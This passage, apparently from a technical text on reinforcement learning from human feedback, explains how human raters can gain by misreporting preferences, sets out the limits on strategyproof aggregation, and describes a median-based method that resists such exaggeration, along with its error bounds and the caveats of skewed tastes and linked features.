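The example also shows that the filter can remove sincere raters even when there is no attack. If 70% of raters prefer short answers and 30% sincerely prefer long ones, the model cannot represent the second group's preference, and the filter may remove that group as hostile. The ranking then becomes more accurate for the majority but no longer represents everyone who voted.

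### Raters who misreport to get their way

Raters with different tastes may also have a reason to lie. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who want the trained model to suit their own taste. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

One example in the paper has two raters and two responses. Each response has two features, which we can think of as detail and humour. Response A has 0.5 units of each, while response B has 0.75 units of detail and no humour. Rater 1 values only detail and rater 2 values only humour.

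| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total with honest reports | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, pretending to dislike humour | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the misreport | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises the raters' total benefit picks A if both raters are honest. If rater 1 pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail, the method picks B. Rater 1's real benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls to zero.

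*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in ordinary training on anonymous comparisons, a rater always gains by exaggerating their true preferences. Someone who would honestly choose the detailed answer 60% of the time does better by choosing it 90% of the time, and exaggerating further always helps them more.

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can reduce the total benefit from near its maximum to almost zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a response that gives this rater a tiny benefit and everyone else none, but that scores highly on a feature nobody cares about. The rater pretends to care about that feature and gets the response chosen. In their example, the rater must report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, so capping how much any one person counts would block this particular attack.

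### The price of making honesty the best policy

Requiring a method to be strategyproof, meaning that it never rewards misreporting, severely limits the available rules. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, when at least three outcomes are possible, the only deterministic strategyproof rule is to let one fixed voter decide. Random rules can also choose between two fixed options, or use a lottery to pick which of these rules to apply.

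Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. Choosing that response gives an average benefit of 0.99, but letting one rater decide gives about 0.1. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method does about $k$ times worse than the best choice in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

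Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this with an extra assumption, that the trained model can vary each feature independently. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each rater values each feature, using only that rater's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible values around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median across raters, allowing for every combination of plausible values.
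4. Choose the behaviour that does best if the least favourable of these medians is the true one.

A rater gains nothing by exaggerating when scores are combined by their median. Suppose five raters value humour at −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The mean is 0.1 and the median is 0.2. If the first rater reports −5 instead of −0.4, the mean falls to −0.82 but the median stays at 0.2. A rater can shift the median only by reporting a value on the other side of it, which moves it away from what they want.

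Because the features are assumed to be independent, the best behaviour sets each one as high or as low as possible, depending on the sign of its median. Without estimation error, the method amounts to a separate majority vote on every feature. Real features are often linked. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer. The two responses in the example above also break the independence assumption, since neither has a lot of both detail and humour.

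With real data, estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. If each rater makes $n$ comparisons and there are $d$ features, the most a rater can gain is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from logarithms and a factor for how well that rater's comparisons cover the possible behaviours. If everyone is honest, the average benefit falls short of the best possible by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+k\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

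again leaving out constants, logarithms and a coverage factor. The first term is the cost of using the median instead of the mean, and the second comes from estimation error. Halving both takes four times as many raters and 64 times as many comparisons from each.

The first term also depends on the median approaching the mean as the number of raters grows. This happens when tastes are spread symmetrically, but not when they are skewed. If 60% of raters value humour at −0.1 and 40% value it at 1, the mean is 0.34, but the median stays at −0.1 however many raters are added. The method would then remove humour, even though 40% of raters value it highly and the rest dislike it only slightly.

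When the same people rate responses over many rounds, a platform can reward honesty later instead of limiting each person's influence now. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a way to weight workers' feedback so that honest answers should earn a worker more influence or payment over the whole run than misreporting. Average regret should also shrink to zero. Future influence motivates only people who expect to return, so this approach suits regular annotators better than one-time visitors.
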